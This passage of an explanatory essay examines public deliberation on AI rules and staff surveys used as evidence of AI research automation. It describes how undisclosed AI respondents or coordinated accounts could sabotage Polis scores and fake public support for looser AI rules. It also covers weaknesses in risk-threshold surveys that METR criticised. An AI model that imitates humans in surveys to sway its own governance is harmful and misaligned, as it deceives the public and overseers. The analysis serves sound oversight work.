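The Meta forum shows how hard the first condition is to meet. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 members of its online panels, and 9.4% of them deliberated. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education and describe them as generalisable to each country's population. But these weights can't correct for any unusual interest in AI among participants. Comparing them with the control group can't either, because its members had also said they wanted to take part.

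The evidence on understanding is better. Before the discussions, 19% of German participants had no opinion on whether chatbots meant for amusement should give unpredictable, edgy answers. Afterwards, 5% had no opinion. An organiser could ask the same people again six months later to test whether such opinions last or just reflected the mood of the weekend event.

A good result should also record who objected and why. The Habermas Machine did fairly well on this in small groups. Its first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave the minority more weight than that. In Polis, a statement that divides the groups scores badly and drops out. The public constitution therefore contains the rules people already agreed on but no record of the disputes that most needed discussion.

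### Whether any of it changed a model's rules

Anthropic adopted little of the public's constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI experiment. In March 2024 it added a principle from the experiment, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. It did not replace its own constitution with the public's.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public views with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and gave their reasons. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the people agreed with it about 80% of the time. (If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, guessing would reach 50%.) The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience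 and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's researchers and an AI model turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the document. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. This is the clearest case of public input changing a developer's written rules, but it was a survey rather than a deliberation. Participants judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. As OpenAI acknowledges, someone might approve of erotica in one example without thinking about children's safety. The company also didn't check the final proposals with the participants, so it can't be sure it understood what they wanted.

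There was more consultation than visible change in the following year. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, which credits many people inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models, with contributing to it. In March the company published the results of a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described what they want from AI. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* explains that the team responsible uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour. Such a study can reveal problems the company hadn't thought of, but Claude users who volunteer aren't a representative sample of everyone Claude affects.

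In November 2025, six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, joined a deliberative poll on AI agents with 503 people in India and the United States. Participants were happy for agents to do routine tasks but wary of medical and financial ones, unless the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated four months later, calls the event a blueprint for further discussion but names no rule or product that changed because of it.

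Lawmakers could use the same method. In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on the proposals in Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about people, for example in hiring and housing. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. A percentage based on 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, so Colorado's legislators could learn little from the poll about a close question in their own state.

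### Legitimacy and the sponsor's control

The main argument for public input is about fairness, so it doesn't require the public to be wiser than the developer. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al.) starts from the fact that a small number of developers set the values of systems that affect everyone. It draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair rather than try to find the true moral theory. People who dislike a rule may still accept it if the procedure for choosing it gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

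The 2026 paper on AI mediation gives the example of how the United States allocates donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, patients and others objected to the allocation formula. After a public consultation in which patients, experts and advocates argued over the trade-offs, it was replaced by a new formula that weighs ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised the change. The process took 20 years, but the participants were arguing about a formula that the authorities were prepared to change.

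Critics reply that a company that sponsors a deliberation controls too much of it. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, all places where it has many users. The guiding questions for the 2025 forum were how people should use AI agents and where they see the most value in them. Participants could ask for safeguards, but the questions presupposed that companies would release agents. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a broader criticism by Oleart and Palomo Hernández, that technical fixes for democracy can take the politics out of political questions.

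Outside review answers part of the criticism. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and civil-society groups vetted the briefing materials for the 2025 forum. Their vetting could make the briefing fairer, but the companies still didn't have to act on the results. The sponsor's control over how the results are used is probably the more serious problem, because a company can praise the advice it likes and ignore the rest.

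A sponsor could limit its own power by stating in advance which decision the results will inform, letting an outside body set the questions, and promising to reply publicly to every recommendation. OpenAI did some of this when it released its data and discussed changes it had rejected. A consultation with no such commitment can still be useful research, but it gives the company little right to claim that the public chose its rules.

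### Organised votes, slanted briefings and biased mediators

The Polis score protects small groups, which also makes it easy to sabotage. Suppose 1,000 people in two groups vote on a statement, and 90% of each group agree, so the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A campaign then adds 100 accounts that vote identically on everything and reject this statement. Overall agreement falls only to 82%, but if Polis treats the new accounts as a third group, that group's near-zero agreement rate brings the score close to zero. This is easier to do on an open website than in a recruited panel, where organisers choose whom to invite.

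Someone who can't join a panel may still be able to influence its briefing. A briefing can mislead even if every statement in it is true, for example by describing one option's risks in detail and the other's in a sentence. Organisers could test how much the briefing affects the panel's judgments, as they would test the summaries in a Delphi panel, by giving a random half of the panel a briefing written by a proposal's supporters and the other half one written by its opponents.

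An AI mediator can bias a discussion without anyone intending it. The second language model predicts what each person would prefer, and Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that its predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. Those people would then have less influence over which statements reach the group. They suggest showing participants the predictions about them so they can correct mistakes. That wouldn't reveal a point that the first model left out of every draft. A person who noticed the omission could raise it in the criticism round, but running the same opinions through mediators from different developers would be a more reliable check.

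### AI systems that answer as people

All these methods assume that the participants are human. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the questions that surveys use to catch bots and careless people. Each completed survey cost about five cents. If honest people pass a check 95% of the time, excluding everyone who fails removes 5% of the people and 0.2% of the bots, which slightly raises the share of bots in the sample.

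This was a test of what one system could do, so it doesn't show how many AI respondents are already in survey panels. But very few could change the result of a process like Collective Constitutional AI. Suppose 88% of both Polis groups agree with a statement, so it scores 0.77 and enters the constitution. If 30 AI respondents, less than 3% of the participants, vote like members of the smaller group on everything else but reject this statement, agreement in that group falls to 82% and the score falls to 0.72, just below the cut-off. At five cents each, they would cost $1.50, plus the cost of getting them into the panel.

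Written reasons, which OpenAI used to interpret its participants' rankings, offer no protection either, because language models are good at producing plausible text. AI systems can also participate by design. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because few people have time to keep returning to a long discussion. Everyone knows that the participants are AI systems and whom each one represents.

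Undisclosed AI respondents would distort any survey, but they do particular harm when the survey is about how to control AI. A developer, or anyone else who wants looser rules, could use them to fake public support for looser rules. The same distortion can happen unintentionally if panel members let a chatbot fill in their answers to save time. The model's trained preferences would then be counted as public opinion, and a developer could use them to write the rules for its next model. A thousand such answers might also look like a strong consensus even though they contain little more information than one answer.

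Impersonating someone is harder in a live video discussion than on an online form, but deliberative polls still recruit and survey people online. An organiser could recruit part of the panel by post, confirm their identities in person, and compare their votes with everyone else's. If the votes still differ after adjusting for age, education and interest in AI, the organiser has reason to rely on the smaller, verified group until somebody can explain the gap.

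## Staff surveys as evidence on whether a model crosses a risk threshold

A developer about to release a model can survey its own employees within days, far faster than it can recruit a public panel. Since late 2025, Anthropic has asked small groups of its technical staff whether a new model could replace a junior AI researcher. It asks because AI that can do AI research could greatly speed up the development of more capable and more dangerous systems.

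Anthropic used to rely on automated tests to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, since a model that failed tasks any junior researcher could manage clearly couldn't do a junior researcher's job. By November 2025, those tests no longer ruled out much. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have shown that a model fell short, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. The tasks are short and clearly specified, so passing them doesn't prove that a model can do the whole job, and Anthropic also asked people who had worked with Claude Opus 4.5 whether it could.

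### Three surveys at Anthropic

| Model | Staff asked | Could it replace a junior researcher? | Self-reported productivity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | None said yes | Median 2×, mean 3.2× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | Five gave answers above the lowest option, and none clearly held to that after follow-up | 1.3× to 8×, median 2× |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | One said yes, and four gave it a 50% chance within three months | Average about 4× |

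Anthropic's system card for its Opus 4.5 model describes the most thorough of the three surveys. Most participants came from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks and kept notes. Anthropic would treat the model as below the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought it could fully automate a junior researcher and their median productivity estimate was below 3×. The first condition would still have been met if eight of the 18 participants had said yes. Using the median also mattered, because a few very large estimates raised the mean to 3.2×, above the cutoff.

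For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools could turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and rated the risk from automated research "very low". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to a release that relied on a staff survey.

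Anthropic relied less on the survey for Mythos Preview. It suspected that the five higher answers would fall if it talked to the participants, but this time it didn't. It placed the model below the threshold mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had spoken to employees and watched how they worked.

OpenAI provided a different kind of inside evidence before it released GPT-5 in 2025, by answering an "assurance checklist" from the evaluator METR about whether the test results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that the answers increased METR's confidence in those results. But because OpenAI answered as a company, its answers couldn't reveal disagreement among its staff.

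### What METR found wrong with the February survey

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified the survey as Anthropic's primary evidence and judged it inadequate. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so fifteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same published result as fifteen who thought it was 1%, though only the 1% estimate fits a "very low" risk.

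The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff were told at the top of the form that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no, and expected the company to correct it.

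Following up only the higher answers biases the result, even if every conversation is honest. Suppose four of 16 people truly think a model crosses the threshold, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. One of the four says no and three of the other 12 say yes, making six yeses. Clarifying only the yeses removes the three mistaken ones and leaves three. Clarifying everyone's answer would also correct the mistaken no, giving the true figure of four.

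METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It also thought the survey overlooked the danger that AI could speed up progress enormously by running every experiment while people chose the direction, even if it wasn't a drop-in replacement for anyone.

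### Reported and measured speed

METR's doubts about self-reports come partly from its own experiments. In a randomised trial in early 2025, it had 16 experienced open-source developers do some tasks with AI and others without. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their working time by about 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

That result is too old to be a good guide to current tools. When METR repeated the work, it concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but it had only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

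People also mean different things by productivity. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* describes an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, who reported a 50% gain. About 27% of the work they did with Claude was tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. Suppose Meg finishes a necessary analysis in 5 hours instead of 10, and makes an optional chart in 1 hour instead of 9. She has done 19 hours' work in 6, so she might report a speed-up of 3.2×. If nobody needed the chart, she did 10 hours' useful work in those 6 hours, a speed-up of 1.7×.

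Even a correct figure for individual productivity doesn't show how fast a company's models are improving. Suppose better algorithms and extra computing power had each supplied half of past progress. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that these matter about equally, so progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Tripling the rate of that progress would then take nine times the labour.

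Cotra works at METR, though not on its study of Anthropic. She estimates that doubling progress today would take a labour speed-up of about 10×, allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12×, which would be enough. But in April, when staff reported about 4×, Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take about 40×, roughly ten times what they reported. The same answer from staff can therefore fall above or below the threshold, depending on how labour speed-up is converted into progress, which staff have no special ability to judge.

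### Eleven weeks inside the company

Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's progress much more directly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the evidence as internal performance data on released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. The main published measure was an index that combines many test scores into one number for each model.

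Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to it in late 2025.

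Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The index also relies heavily on well-specified tasks, where AI tends to do best.

METR published a criticism of Anthropic's August risk report on the same day. Anthropic had said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR, which had read a private version of the report and other unpublished data, agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk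 Report*, 2026).

That kind of access matters a great deal. For its September evaluation of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had run few tests of its own and relied mainly on what the company supplied, including 212 test scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

Anthropic's threshold is met if the company observes or expects a doubling of progress and AI is a plausible cause. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones.

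Some well-informed outsiders had expected a much smaller speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast only 1.15× to 1.3× for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### What forecasters expected in 2025

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute had put the acceleration question to eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters in a 2025 pilot. They asked whether any two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, which means progress three times as fast. They defined progress as growth in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. For example, if computing power doubles and algorithms need half as much of it, effective compute grows fourfold.

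| Median forecast of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no further information | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR's later finding suggests that 8% is low, but it doesn't settle the question because it concerns one company and uses a different index and baseline.

The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. So even if staff clearly answered "yes" in a survey, people could still disagree about what would follow.

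The groups differed far more about the effects on society. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year or a greater risk of a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap did not close when the groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, whereas the superforecasters were split, so the two groups may have been picturing different scenarios. The study had only 18 participants, and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so a larger study could easily produce different medians.

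### A small panel that the employer knows by name

A survey of employees resembles a Delphi panel but lacks most of its protections. Anthropic could identify the five people who gave higher answers and write to them. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Staff also know that a "yes" could bring costly security measures or delay a release, and some may own shares in the company.

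Surveying heavy users reaches the people who know the model best, but they may use it heavily because it suits their work. The later survey covered more varied roles, but 16 people is still a small sample. If a tenth of all technical staff thought a model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them 19% of the time.

Developers still have good reason to survey their staff, who can try an unreleased model on real work and notice weaknesses that short tests miss. Participants said, for example, that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage ambiguous week-long projects and didn't know the company's priorities. Surveys are also much quicker. The Opus 4.5 survey took about 40 hours of staff time, whereas METR's assessment took about 1,100 (the equivalent of two and a half people working for 11 weeks), which is too long for a developer to repeat for every model. Anthropic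 also deserves some credit for publishing inconvenient answers.

### A better survey for the next model

Anthropic could remove most of these faults and still have an answer in under two weeks. METR has recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and the option to give any percentage. A fuller redesign might work like this:

1. An outside evaluator randomly selects 30 staff, ten of them heavy users, and recruits ten outside researchers. The outsiders get three days with the model. The evaluator keeps the names, and managers see only numbered answers.
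2. Panellists receive descriptions of ten projects that each took a junior researcher about a week. For each one, they estimate the probability that the model could complete it within three months, using tools that two engineers could build in that time. The project's original supervisor must accept the work without knowing who did it.
3. They also estimate the chance that the company's capability index will rise at twice its old rate over the next six months. To measure speed, they list five recent tasks, the hours each took, the hours it would have taken without AI, and whether they would have done it at all.
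4. Everyone submits these estimates privately, with written reasons and an example of the model's work.
5. The evaluator shows the panel all the answers and reasons, separating staff from outsiders, and puts the same clarifying questions to everyone.
6. Panellists estimate again. The evaluator averages the second answers, as in the IDEA protocol, and publishes both rounds.
7. The company commits beforehand to a full investigation if either group's average passes a set level, such as a 20% chance of doubled progress.
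8. After three months, engineers run the model on the ten projects, and the evaluator scores the forecasts.

Suppose Nina gave every project a 20% chance, Omar gave every one 60%, and the model completed five of the ten. Nina's Brier score is (5 × 0.64 + 5 × 0.04)/10 = 0.34, and Omar's is (5 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.36)/10 = 0.26, so Omar did better. One round is weak evidence of who is the better judge, because all ten results depend on the same model. After several releases, the evaluator could give more weight to people with good records.

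The company could check claimed speedups by choosing a few small tasks at random for staff to do without AI. If staff typically report a 3× speedup and the measured speedup is 2×, an overseer knows roughly how far to discount the next survey.

At four hours each, 40 panellists would need 160 hours, about a seventh of the time METR's assessment took. Some weaknesses would remain. In a small team, colleagues could recognise who wrote a reason, and anyone who saw the results early could profit from them on a prediction market. Outsiders who learn about the model from the same test scores as the staff may make the same mistakes. The ten projects would expose a shared error, but only after three months, and the company may well have released the model by then.
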